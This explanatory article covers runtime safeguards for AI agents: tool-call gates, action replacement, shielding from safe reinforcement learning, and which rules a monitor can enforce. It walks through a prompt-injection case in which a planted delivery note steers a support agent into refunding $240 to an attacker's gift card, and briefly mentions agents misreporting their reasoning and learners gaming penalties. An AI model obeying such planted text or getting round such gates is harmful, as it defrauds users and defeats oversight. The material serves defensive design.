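# Replacing unsafe actions and auditing at several levels as runtime safeguards for AI agents

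## How an AI agent acts and where a safeguard can step in

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a database search, a command line or an email account, and adding a program, usually called the harness, that runs those tools at the model's request. Companies already use agents to write software, answer customers and move money, so a model's mistake can delete a folder or send money to a stranger.

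Runtime safeguards check what an agent does while it is working. Some replace an unsafe action with a safer one, which is called action replacement. Others have several auditors examine single actions, whole tasks and everything a company's agents have done over a longer period. Knowing how an agent gets from a request to an effect in the world helps explain what each kind of safeguard can do.

### The agent loop

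Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way:

1. The harness puts together a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request and whatever has happened so far. This text is the model's context.
2. The model reads the context and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments.
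3. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs the tool.
4. The harness adds the tool's output to the context and queries the model again.

The cycle repeats until the model gives an answer with no tool call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* uses the example of a request to fix failing tests. The model first calls the command line to run the tests, and three fail. It then reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again, and only then writes a message to the user. Larger jobs can take dozens or hundreds of calls. A session is all the steps an agent takes on one task.

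The third step matters most for safety. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* stresses that the model only emits a request, which the harness then executes. Until then, a tool call is only text, and the harness can handle it however its programmers choose. A tool call at this stage is a proposed action, and the software that decides whether it runs is a gate.

One advantage of a gate over an instruction in the prompt is that it applies its rule from outside the context, so the rule still holds if the model overlooks or loses the instruction. The model receives everything in the context as one long text and can overlook a sentence in it. When a session grows too long, the harness also replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

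### A support agent and a planted note

An online shop, for example, might use an agent to answer its customers. The agent has three tools, which let it look up an order, issue a refund and send an email. When an item arrives damaged, the shop refunds its price to the card the customer used.

A customer writes that a $40 lamp, part of a $240 order, arrived broken. The agent looks up the order. The record includes a delivery note, which outside couriers can edit. Somebody has typed into the note that staff have verified the case and that the full amount should go to a certain gift card. The agent then proposes refunding $240 to that gift card.

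This is prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in material that an agent reads to make it act against its user. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything. The shop's case is close to one in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), where text in a tool's output leads a retail agent to settle a price difference through an attacker's gift card. Even without an attacker, the agent might issue an improper refund by misreading the order and refunding all of it.

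### Before, between and after

Before the model proposes anything, developers can control what enters its context and which tools it has. A filter can inspect the customer's message, but it would miss this attack because the message is honest and the attack arrives later, in the order record. The harness could label the delivery note as coming from outside, or leave it out. The bluntest measure is to remove the refund tool, which would make the agent much less useful to the shop.

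A gate checks an action after the agent proposes it and before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* describes a typical way to build one with hooks, which are functions that the harness calls at fixed points in the loop. A hook placed before a tool call receives the tool's name and arguments. It can allow the call, deny it, ask a person, defer it until later or rewrite the arguments. If several hooks disagree, a denial overrides the other decisions.

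A safeguard can miss an unsafe action if it runs too late or in the wrong place. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes checks that by default run at the same time as the agent and raise an alarm if they find a problem. This avoids delay, but a refund may go through before the alarm is raised. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* notes that when several agents pass work along a chain, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the one that gives the final answer. It advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

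The harness can also limit the damage from actions that do run. One way is to use a sandbox, a restricted environment in which an agent can act freely because its effects on the outside are limited. *AgentTrust*, a 2026 system for intercepting tool calls, treats sandboxes as a complement, since they constrain where an action runs and a gate can work on top of them. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the product's own command-line tool, so tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits. A sandbox is little help to the shop, because a refund has to take effect outside it.

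After the effect, a safeguard can only discover the problem and try to repair it. Deleting the exchange from the agent's context does not bring the money back. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) list what an operator has to establish at this point: why the agent acted, which input caused the action, and whether the recovery restored a safe state. This requires good records. Shah and Kathrotia argue that the harness should write them, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted, and should store them where the agent cannot modify them. Each record contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous one, so that later tampering can be detected. For the shop, a useful record would include the refund, the delivery note, and where the note came from.

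### Five responses to one refund

Even when it is clear that the $240 refund breaks the rules, the shop still has to decide what to do about it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) treats this decision as a separate problem, called enforcement. The shop's gate has five options.

It can allow the refund, perhaps because nobody wrote a rule about gift cards. The attacker then has $240, and the customer is still waiting for $40.

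A safeguard can block the refund. The harness then does not run the tool, and the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed. Blocking prevents the payment but does not by itself resolve the customer's request.

The gate can replace the refund with one of $40 to the original card. In a simple example of replacement from Anthropic's documentation, a hook changes the path of every file write to redirect it into a sandbox folder. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for writing safety rules, and a rule can invoke a predefined action when a check fails. For the shop, that action might be to put the refund on hold. Sankar and colleagues go further and search for a nearby call that the rules permit and that keeps the user's intent. If an account has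 spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend 70, the search can reduce the 70 to 40, if the task allows a smaller amount. Replacement usually requires more information than blocking. Checking which card paid for the order is enough to reject the gift card, but issuing the right refund also requires finding out which item broke and what it cost.

The gate can also return a rejected call to the agent for revision, along with a reason, for example that the gift card did not pay for this order and that the amount exceeds the price of the lamp. The agent then makes a new proposal, which the gate checks as well. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of retries. After that, the gate blocks the call for good and alerts a person, who receives the whole history. Unlike replacement, where the safeguard supplies the better action, revision requires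 the model to produce it.

Finally, the gate can refer the case to a person. OpenAI's documentation gives the example of a support agent that proposes to cancel an order. The harness records an interruption, saves the run's state, and continues the same run once somebody has approved or rejected the call. It matters who decides, because a member of staff can check the shop's rules, while the customer can say whether the gift card was their idea. Sankar and colleagues accept a customer's confirmation only from a trusted screen, for one exact proposal, and only once, so a note claiming that the customer has agreed is not enough. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) separates asking from refusing because systems with only a yes-or-no verdict have to send the user every case they cannot resolve.

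### Misses and false blocks

A gate can go wrong in two ways. In a hypothetical month, it handles 1,000 proposed actions, and staff later review them all and mark the harmful ones.

| | Gate let it run | Gate stopped it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 931 | 49 | 980 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that a safeguard lets through, here 3 out of 20, or 15%. The false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, here 49 out of 980, or 5%.

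The miss rate and the false-block rate need to be read together, because a gate can reach a miss rate of zero by stopping every action, or a false-block rate of zero by allowing every action. When harmful actions are rare, even a low false-block rate can mean that most stopped actions are harmless. In the table, the false-block rate is 5%, but 49 of the 66 stopped actions, about three in four, were harmless. Needless stops also become more likely as sessions get longer. If an agent makes 30 harmless calls and the gate errs independently on each at that rate, the chance of at least one needless stop is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

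"Stopped" covers four of the five responses in this table, but they do different amounts of harm when they are unnecessary. A needless referral takes a minute of somebody's time, while a needless replacement could leave a customer who was owed $240 with $40, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Sankar and colleagues use two tests for whether a call is harmful. One is whether it breaks their formal rules, which replaying the records shows exactly. The other is whether a second language model judges that it broke the shop's written policy. This second test covers requirements that the formal rules leave out, but the model can be wrong. Miss rates based on different definitions of harm are not directly comparable.

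### Why text filters and training are different

Llama Guard, a widely used content filter, classifies the text going into and out of a chatbot by type of harm, such as violence or hate speech. *SAFETY SENTRY* describes this approach as treating safety as "a property of text in isolation". But the shop's refund request contains no offensive words, and the same request could be proper for a different order. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The transfer should go through if Bob is the user's son, but another Bob could be a new colleague. To distinguish these cases, a check needs facts about the recipient that aren't in the request. An action check therefore looks at the tool, its arguments and the state of the world, including who owns the order, what has already happened and what the customer has approved. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a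 2026 survey, also concludes that agents with tools need checks on arguments and downstream effects as well as on text.

Training changes which actions a model is likely to propose, wherever the model is used and whichever tools it has. A gate leaves the model unchanged and acts only on the calls that pass through it. It needs no access to the model's internals, and a shop can change its refund rule overnight without retraining anything. *AgentTrust* (2026) presents the two as complementary because an external check can catch mistakes that a trained model still makes. When training reduces the number of bad proposals, the gate also has fewer to miss.

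### What the two safeguards are for

Action replacement aims to prevent harm without giving up the task. Blocking protects the shop's money but leaves the customer with a broken lamp, and if that happens often enough, the shop will be tempted to make the gate less strict. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PROVISO* that judging a proposed action in isolation forces a trade-off between security and usefulness. Their system compares the action with an available alternative before committing to either. In some settings, an alternative is essential because the agent cannot simply do nothing. If a safeguard rejects one manoeuvre by a self-driving car at speed, it must choose another. Action replacement assumes that a safe alternative exists and that the safeguard can recognise it.

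Auditing at several levels is meant to catch what a check on one action cannot. Suppose the attacker switches from gift cards to claiming a broken $40 lamp on each of a dozen genuine orders, under different names. Each refund follows the rules and each session looks ordinary, so the pattern appears only when someone compares sessions across the deployment. Using several levels also saves compute and reviewers' time, because a lightweight check can cover every action and pass only the doubtful ones to a stronger model or a person. OpenAI recommends layers because a single guardrail is unlikely to give enough protection. But layers add protection only to the extent that they miss different things, and an auditor that reads the same delivery note as the agent may be misled by it too.

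## What it means to replace an unsafe action, and when safety is guaranteed

Engineers developed action replacement for robots and vehicles before anyone connected language models to tools. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually learns which actions lead to higher rewards. Because an error during this process could crash a drone, for example, researchers place software between the learner and the machine to stop or change dangerous actions. Under certain conditions, they can prove that the machine never enters a dangerous state.

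### Safe actions and provably safe actions

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives definitions that fit most of this research. A state *s* describes the world at one moment, for example a robot's position and speed. A state is safe if it meets every safety requirement. When the agent proposes an action *a* in state *s*, a safety function φ(*s*, *a*) returns 1 if it can verify the action and 0 if it cannot.

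φ verifies an action only if every state the action might lead to is safe and has at least one further action that φ can verify. If φ required only that the next state be safe, the agent could reach a safe state with no safe way to continue.

Actions that pass this check are called provably safe. φ may reject some harmless actions because it cannot verify them, but it must never pass a harmful one. A state is provably safe if it has at least one provably safe action.

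The replacement rule is then short:

- If φ(*s*, *a*) = 1, the safeguard carries out *a*.
- If φ(*s*, *a*) = 0, the safeguard carries out ψ(*s*) instead, where ψ is a replacement function that always returns a provably safe action.

Krasowski and colleagues found two main versions of ψ in the literature. One returns a fallback action from a controller already shown to be safe, such as an emergency brake. The other picks at random from all provably safe actions. Both depend only on the state, not on the action the agent proposed, so the replacement may be unrelated to what the agent was trying to achieve.

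### A robot between two walls

Two other methods keep unsafe actions from running. Action projection runs the safe action closest to the proposed one. Action masking limits the agent to safe actions before it chooses.

Suppose a robot stands at position 0 on a line, with walls at −2 and 2. In one step it can move by any amount from −5 to 5, and it stops completely after each move. It may touch a wall but not go through it, so the safe moves run from −2 to 2. The agent proposes a move of 4.

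| Method | Result if the agent proposes 4 | Result if the agent proposes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with a fixed fallback (stay put) | 0 | 1 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | any value from −2 to 2 | 1 |
| Projection | 2 | 1 |
| Masking, by rescaling | 1.6 | 0.4 |

If an agent has only a few possible actions, masking can delete the unsafe ones from the list. That does not work for a continuous range of actions, so Krasowski and colleagues propose scaling the whole range to fit the safe one. Here the whole range runs from −5 to 5 and the safe range from −2 to 2. The proposed 4 is 9 units above the bottom of the whole range, so it becomes 9 × 4/10 − 2 = 1.6. The same formula turns a harmless proposal of 1 into 0.4, whereas replacement and projection would leave it at 1.

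The formula also requires both ranges to have the same centre. If the robot stood at position 1, its safe moves would run from −3 to 1. The largest subrange centred at 0 runs from −1 to 1, so the agent would lose half of its safe moves.

Projection seems the most attractive method here because it preserves most of the intended movement, but it leaves the robot pressed against the wall. In their tests, Krasowski and colleagues observed that projecting to the edge of the safe range often leaves few safe actions for the next step, and that a small numerical error can put the result outside the safe range.

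### Why the check has to look ahead

Now suppose the robot has momentum. In each step the agent can change the robot's speed by −1, 0 or 1, and the robot then moves by its new speed. The robot is at position 0, moving towards the right-hand wall at a speed of 2, and the agent proposes to keep that speed.

A check of the next position alone would approve this, since position 2 is still within the walls. But the robot would arrive there with a speed of 2. Even the hardest braking would only reduce that to 1, and the next step would take the robot to 3, through the wall. If it instead brakes immediately, it moves to position 1 at a speed of 1 and can then stop there. φ therefore has to reject the proposal to keep going, one step before anything visibly goes wrong.

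The fallback has to change too. In the first version, the robot could always stay put. With momentum, a robot that keeps its speed unchanged coasts into the wall, so the fallback has to be braking that starts in time to stop.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced this approach to reinforcement learning, with planning ahead as a central part. It describes a shield, which is software that engineers compute in advance from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. In one example, a hot water tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow. Opening the inlet valve adds up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear, so opening it can raise the level by 6 litres if nobody draws water. The shield therefore blocks any attempt to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

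Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by treating the problem as a game between the system and its environment. The environment may do anything the model permits, and the system wins if it avoids unsafe states forever. For the tank, this game has 602 states. The shield permits exactly those actions that keep the system in a state from which it can still win, so it is as permissive as possible given the model. They call this property minimum interference.

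A shield can sit in front of the agent and supply a list of safe actions, which is now called masking, or sit behind the agent and correct unsafe choices, which is now called replacement. A shield behind the agent also works with a finished agent that has no information about the shield. In a refinement by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent submits several actions in order of preference. The shield carries out the first safe one and chooses its own action only if the whole list is unsafe.

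### Why a safe start is enough

The central result in Krasowski and colleagues' framework is that a system that starts in a provably safe state can remain in safe states until the end of its task. The proof follows from the definitions:

1. The starting state is provably safe, so it has at least one action that φ verifies.
2. The system carries out such an action. By the definition of φ, every state that this action can lead to is safe and has a verified action of its own.
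3. Whichever of these states occurs, the system is again in a provably safe state, so the same reasoning applies to the next step.
4. This continues until the task ends. The last state only has to be safe, because no action follows it.

For the robot with momentum, the only verified action at position 0 and speed 2 is to brake. At position 1 and speed 1, φ verifies both braking and keeping the speed, because the robot could still stop at the wall. It doesn't verify accelerating, which would take the robot to position 3.

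The result shows only that a safe course exists. The replacement rule keeps the system on such a course, because every action that runs has been verified. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its proposals, so it holds for an untrained network that acts at random and would hold for an agent under an attacker's control. The main attraction of the approach is that nobody needs to understand or trust the agent.

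We have to trust φ instead. Its model of the world must cover everything relevant to safety, including the worst possible disturbances. The system must also observe its state accurately enough. If the robot's sensor reports position 0 when the robot is at 1, φ will approve moves that end in a collision.

### What the experiments found

Early experiments mostly tested whether a safeguard hinders learning. Alshiekh and colleagues used small grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari submarine game Seaquest. A shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield prevented violations of two rules about when to surface and did not affect performance. Each shield for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took about two seconds or less to compute.

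Krasowski and colleagues later compared replacement, projection and masking on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that could move only in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and repeated each training run with ten random seeds. Learners using any of the three methods never violated the safety requirements, but learners without a safeguard violated them during training on the quadrotor task.

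In these experiments, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and required fewer interventions than projection. Training improved further when the researchers deducted some reward each time the safeguard intervened. With a continuous version of PPO, the safeguard replaced 23% of actions in test flights after ordinary training and 10% after training with the penalty, and the average reward improved from −0.39 to −0.28. Without any safeguard, the same algorithm had a violation rate of 94%.

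The ranking is tentative. With the same algorithm and no penalty, projection scored −0.31, better than replacement, and Krasowski and colleagues say more research is needed before anyone makes substantial claims about the most promising method. The absence of violations was expected from the proof, since the researchers knew the equations of motion and set the limits on the disturbances. It confirms that their software does what the theory requires, but it isn't evidence that engineers could build an equally reliable φ for a messier environment.

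Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, help explain why penalties work. In the wall example, proposals of 2.1, 3 and 5 all project to 2 and earn the same reward, so the learner has no way to distinguish a near miss like 2.1 from a proposal as far off as 5. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction makes the difference visible in the reward. However, Krasowski and colleagues warn that with penalties, a learner might find ways to score well that its designers did not intend.

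*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safeguard need not permanently limit what an agent can achieve. If the safeguard intervenes only when an action would lead out of the largest possible set of safe states, an agent that trains with it can eventually do as well as the best safe agent. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, agents with the safeguard had no safety violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of agents without one. The proof assumes that a safeguard this permissive exists. Real ones are usually more cautious, and too much caution reduces performance. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stands at the side of the road forever.

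### When some risk is acceptable

The guarantee so far is absolute, in that the probability of harm is zero. In many settings every useful action carries some risk, and a shield that tolerates none would block almost everything. It seems natural to relax the requirement and ask that the total probability of harm stay below a limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that this changes the problem considerably. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of actions whose results depend partly on chance.)

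One popular kind of shield blocks an action if it raises the risk by more than a set factor, but the permitted risks add up. In one of Heck and colleagues' examples, such a shield can allow each of two risky choices, and an agent that makes both raises the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.271.

Heck and colleagues also prove that, for any limit on the probability of harm strictly between 0 and 1, there are situations in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and leave every acceptable agent alone. Their example is equivalent to a coin toss that sends an agent into one of two rooms, each offering a harmless action and one that certainly causes harm. If the limit is 50%, an agent that would cause harm in only one of the rooms is within it, but an agent that would cause harm in both is not. When an agent in the left room is about to take the harmful action, the shield cannot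 determine what that agent would have done in the right room, so it must risk either interfering with an acceptable agent or letting through an unacceptable one.

A shield can assume the worst about unobserved paths, but in Heck and colleagues' experiments this permitted only the same actions as a shield with zero tolerance. It can instead assume the best, but then it blocks very little and gives a weaker guarantee. Their preferred solution starts with a strict shield and uses records of earlier runs to gradually permit more actions, checking each time that the total risk stays within the limit. This gave a real guarantee with far fewer interventions, although it can require many records.

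The same arithmetic applies to any gate that approves actions with a "low" estimated risk. If each of 100 actions has an independent 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) limits the total risk by dividing a fixed risk budget among the steps. To keep the total below 1% over 1,000 steps, each step could be allowed a 0.001% risk.

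### Why commands and emails have no nearest safe action

Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, which is simple to define for a robot's movements or the amount of a refund. Krasowski and colleagues note that such a measure may be impossible to define when actions are separate options rather than points on a scale. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) likewise offers projection only for actions that consist of real numbers.

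In shell commands, for example, how similar two commands look is a poor guide to how similar their consequences are. The command `rm -r ~/build` deletes one folder, but with a stray space, `rm -r ~ /build` deletes the user's entire home directory. The command `find ~/build -delete` looks quite different from the first command but has the same effect. The consequences also depend on what is in the folders.

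For emails, the closest safe action also depends on the user's purpose. Suppose an agent proposes to send a customer list to an outside address. It could instead send the message without the list, send the list with the names removed, send everything to a colleague, or save a draft. If the user mistyped a colleague's address, changing the recipient is the smallest correction. If the user meant to write to an outside partner, removing the names might be the smallest. A measure of distance would have to account for what the user wanted, which is the difficult judgement projection was supposed to avoid.

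Even when actions are numbers, there may be no single nearest safe action. Markgraf and colleagues therefore assume that the safe actions form a convex set, meaning one without gaps or dents. If a robot can safely move by −2 to −1 or by 1 to 2, and the agent proposes 0, then −1 and 1 are equally close but lead in opposite directions. The nearest safe action can also be the wrong one. Suppose the shop owes a customer $40, the agent proposes a $240 gift card refund, and the shop's only rule is that refunds go to the original card. The closest permitted action is then to refund $240 to that card, which is still $200 too much.

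Choosing at random from the safe actions makes even less sense here, because the agent could send an arbitrary permitted email. Masking can remove a tool from an agent's list, but it cannot check every possible command one by one. A fixed fallback is easier to transfer because it needs no measure of distance and takes no longer to find when there are more possible actions. Alshiekh and colleagues' ranked list would also work, because the agent supplies the alternatives. Developers can also write rules specifying a permitted tool call for particular cases.

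### Five premises

The robot's guarantee extends to any agent for which five premises hold:

1. **The rule captures the harm.** For the robot, the harm is hitting a wall, and the rule forbids exactly that.
2. **The checker passes nothing unsafe.** It may reject harmless actions, but its miss rate has to be zero.
3. **A safe alternative always exists.** Whenever the checker rejects a proposal, there is something else that the system can safely do.
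4. **Every action passes through the check.** The robot has no second motor that the agent can use without the safeguard.
5. **The intervention does not cause harm later.** Stopping or changing an action must not create a new danger.

In Krasowski and colleagues' framework, the last premise holds automatically because φ also verifies the replacement, which guarantees a safe way to continue. A gate that checks only the agent's proposals and assumes its own fallback is harmless does not provide this guarantee.

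### Is there always something safe to do?

Engineers can often establish before a machine starts that a safe alternative will exist. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always has at least one action to permit, because it keeps the system in states from which the game is still winnable. The proof holds only if the system starts in such a state and the environment behaves as modeled.

The starting state matters because a machine can be within its limits but no longer able to avoid breaking them. *Recovery-based Shielding* calls such states irrecoverable. The robot at position 2 with a speed of 2 is in one, because it has not hit anything yet but no action can prevent the collision. From a recoverable state, a backup controller can still steer the system to a region where it can stay safe indefinitely. The safeguard has to intervene while the system is still in such a state.

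One practical technique is to always have an escape plan ready. Before the machine takes a step, the safeguard looks for a sequence of actions that would then bring it to a safe resting state, such as a standstill. If the safeguard cannot find a new plan after that step, the machine follows the rest of the old one. A car, for example, would move forward only if it could still brake to a stop afterwards.

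Even so, the premise does not strictly hold in traffic. Another driver can hit a stationary car, so no action guarantees that there will be no collision. Krasowski and colleagues report that researchers often settle for a weaker requirement, that the vehicle must not cause an accident. Unavoidable collisions caused by others do not count as violations under this requirement, so people can be injured even when the guarantee holds.

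Computing which states are recoverable is also hard. According to Krasowski and colleagues, one exact method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, becomes impractical for systems with more than four state variables. Oh and colleagues point to neural networks that approximate the result for larger systems, such as walking robots, but an approximation can be wrong about whether a state is recoverable. The computation is easier when software has a complete description of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that automatically generates a model of a grid world, calculates the risk of every action in every state, and masks the unsafe actions throughout training.

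No such description exists for most of what a language-model agent does. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) still applies the control approach to these agents, but learns both parts of the safeguard from experience. A monitor predicts whether the agent's current output will lead to a violation later, and a fallback policy changes unsafe actions into safer ones. Its tests cover simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance. Because the fallback is learned, there is no proof that it will find a safe action in every situation, or that one exists.

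Software agents have an advantage over cars and drones because holding an action back is usually a safe fallback, as it is for the robot that stops after every move. A file that an agent does not delete stays where it is, and an unsent email usually harms nobody. This fallback is not available when an agent has taken a website offline for an update, because refusing its next command could leave the site down.

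## Which rules a check on proposed actions can enforce

The robot only had to avoid going through a wall, but software agents also have to do certain things, such as confirm a payment or bring a website back online after an update. A gate that responds to proposed actions can stop a harmful one, but it can't act when an agent fails to propose a necessary one. Computer scientists worked out many of the consequences of this long before language models existed.

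### "Never" and "eventually"

Alpern and Schneider (1985) distinguish two kinds of rule in *Defining Liveness*. A safety property forbids a bad event. Any violation happens at a definite step, and nothing later can repair it. For example, "never refund more than the customer paid" is a safety property, and the shop breaks it at the step where it issues an excessive refund. A liveness property requires a good event to happen eventually, such as "every customer who returns a lamp eventually gets a refund". However long the customer has waited, the shop could still pay tomorrow, so no finite record can prove that the shop broke the rule.

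More formally, a history is an infinite sequence of steps, and a prefix is a finite number of steps from its start. A rule is a safety property if every history that breaks it has a prefix after which all continuations break it too. A rule is a liveness property if every prefix has at least one continuation that satisfies it. Alpern and Schneider prove that any rule about single histories combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Refund exactly the price of a returned lamp" means never refunding a wrong amount (safety) and eventually refunding the right one (liveness).

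"Safety" is a technical term here, so a rule that every email must begin with "Dear" counts as a safety property, but an open-ended duty to warn people about a data leak does not.

### Monitors that stop a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that observe a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties, because their decisions cannot depend on future steps. If a rule is not a safety property, some sequence of steps breaks it even though no step makes the violation certain, so there is no point at which the monitor must intervene.

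In one of Schneider's examples, a rule forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and in the second it halts any attempt to send. In another example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing.

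A check that works by halting the program also cannot enforce some safety properties. Suppose no user may wait more than 60 seconds for a resource. The breach occurs at a definite moment, but halting the program does not prevent it, because time keeps passing. Halting would work if the limit were 60 program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps.

### Monitors that hold actions back

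*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a stronger monitor called an edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert its own. This lets it hold an action back and release it later. For example, it can withhold a payment while the program continues as if the payment had been accepted, then release both the payment and the confirmation once the program issues the confirmation. The monitor never sends a payment that the program doesn't confirm. This enforces "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", which is not a safety property. Databases use the same idea in transactions, where a group of changes takes effect together or not at all.

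The method works only if there are moments when all the actions held so far satisfy the rule. Ligatti and colleagues show how this can fail with a program that opens and closes resources, and the same problem can arise with payments. Suppose each confirmation belongs to a particular payment, and the program always makes the next payment before confirming the previous one. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but there is always at least one still unconfirmed. An edit automaton that must keep the actions in order would hold them forever.

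The monitor must also be able to simulate an action convincingly while it decides whether to allow it. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send the email.

### Ray's theorem for tool calls

Many tool calls are like that email, because they take effect outside the harness and nobody can withdraw them. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which rules a gate can enforce on such calls. The gate receives one proposed action at a time, knows which actions have already taken effect, and must allow the proposal, block it or replace it. Ray counts a rule as enforced if the gate meets two requirements:

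- **Soundness:** whatever the agent proposes, the actions that run never break the rule.
- **Transparency:** if the agent's proposals would comply with the rule anyway, the gate lets each one through unchanged when the agent proposes it.

Without transparency, a gate could enforce any ban by blocking everything.

The theorem rests on three main assumptions. Actions are irreversible once they run. A blocked action has no effect on the outside world. And where a rule depends on a judgement, such as whether an email contains personal data, the gate receives the correct answer. Under these assumptions, a gate can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can work out, from the history and the proposal, whether the next action would break it. (The rule must also permit at least one history.)

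One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate tracks the history's status under the rule and blocks any action that would break the rule. It is sound because every action that runs has passed this test and blocked actions never enter the history. It is transparent because a compliant agent never proposes an action that fails the test.

Conversely, no gate can enforce a rule that is not a safety property. Suppose the rule is "every payment is eventually confirmed", and an agent proposes a payment and then an endless series of order look-ups, with no confirmation. A transparent gate has to allow the payment, because a confirmation could still follow, and it has to allow each look-up for the same reason. The gate therefore allows the entire history, which breaks the rule, so it cannot be sound. The same argument applies to any rule that is not a safety property, because some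 history always breaks such a rule even though each of its prefixes could still have been extended to a compliant history. Ray shows that a gate that makes random choices faces the same limit.

For a gate to enforce a rule, a program must also be able to check whether a list of actions breaks the rule. A sound and transparent gate provides such a check, because it changes a list exactly when the list breaks the rule.

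### What replacement adds

Letting the gate replace actions does not allow it to enforce any more rules. In the payment example, under transparency, the gate may not replace the payment with something different, because a confirmation might still come, and replacing it with an equivalent payment changes nothing. Schneider also remarked that substituting an acceptable step for an unacceptable one makes no material difference to what a monitor can enforce.

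When the gate mistakenly blocks a harmless action, a safe replacement can still preserve some of the useful work. Ray assigns a loss of 1 to each needless block and assumes that a safe replacement loses at most a fraction ℓ of that. If the false-block rate is α, replacement reduces the expected loss per harmless action from α to at most ℓα. For example, if the false-block rate is 5% and replacements keep four fifths of an action's value (ℓ = 0.2), the loss falls from 0.05 to 0.01. This holds only if the gate always has a replacement available that keeps the history within the rule.

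Ray's measure covers only harmless proposals, so it leaves out the benefit of correcting a harmful one. In the lamp refund case, even a justified block leaves the customer without a refund.

### Four rules

Ray's running example is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money. The first three rules below come from this example, and the fourth is the payment rule again.

| Rule | Can a gate enforce it? | What it must remember | What it must judge |
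|---|---|---|---|
| No recipient gets more than $500 a day | Yes | A total for each recipient and day | Nothing |
| No email after the user revokes access | Yes | Whether the user has revoked access | Nothing |
| No personal data to unapproved recipients | Only as well as it can recognise personal data | The approved list | Whether the email contains personal data |
| Every payment is eventually confirmed | No | No amount of memory is enough | – |

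To enforce the daily cap, the gate adds the proposed amount to the recipient's total for that day and blocks or reduces any transfer that would take the total over $500. The gate keeps a separate total for each day, so it never has to reset one. The date must come from a clock that the agent cannot influence, because a false date would let the agent exceed the cap.

The revocation rule needs only a flag that switches once, much like Schneider's rule against sending after reading a file. The difficulty is defining "send". Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule must cover them all. For an agent, these could include a command-line tool or a message it scheduled before the user revoked access.

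Simple rules like these can also be checked in advance. Ray proves that a program can determine whether a cap or a revocation rule could ever block anything, which would expose some badly written rules. No program can do this in every case for a richer rule language with two counters that can go down as well as up.

The personal-data rule is a safety property because sending the forbidden email is a definite step. A check can easily look up the recipient, but deciding whether the email contains personal data requires judging its meaning. Ray's theorem assumes that this judgement is correct, and the language models Ray tested as judges were far from perfect. A stricter rule, that emails must reveal nothing about the customer file, is even harder to enforce. Schneider explains that whether information leaks can depend on what a program would have done with different data, which no single history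 contains.

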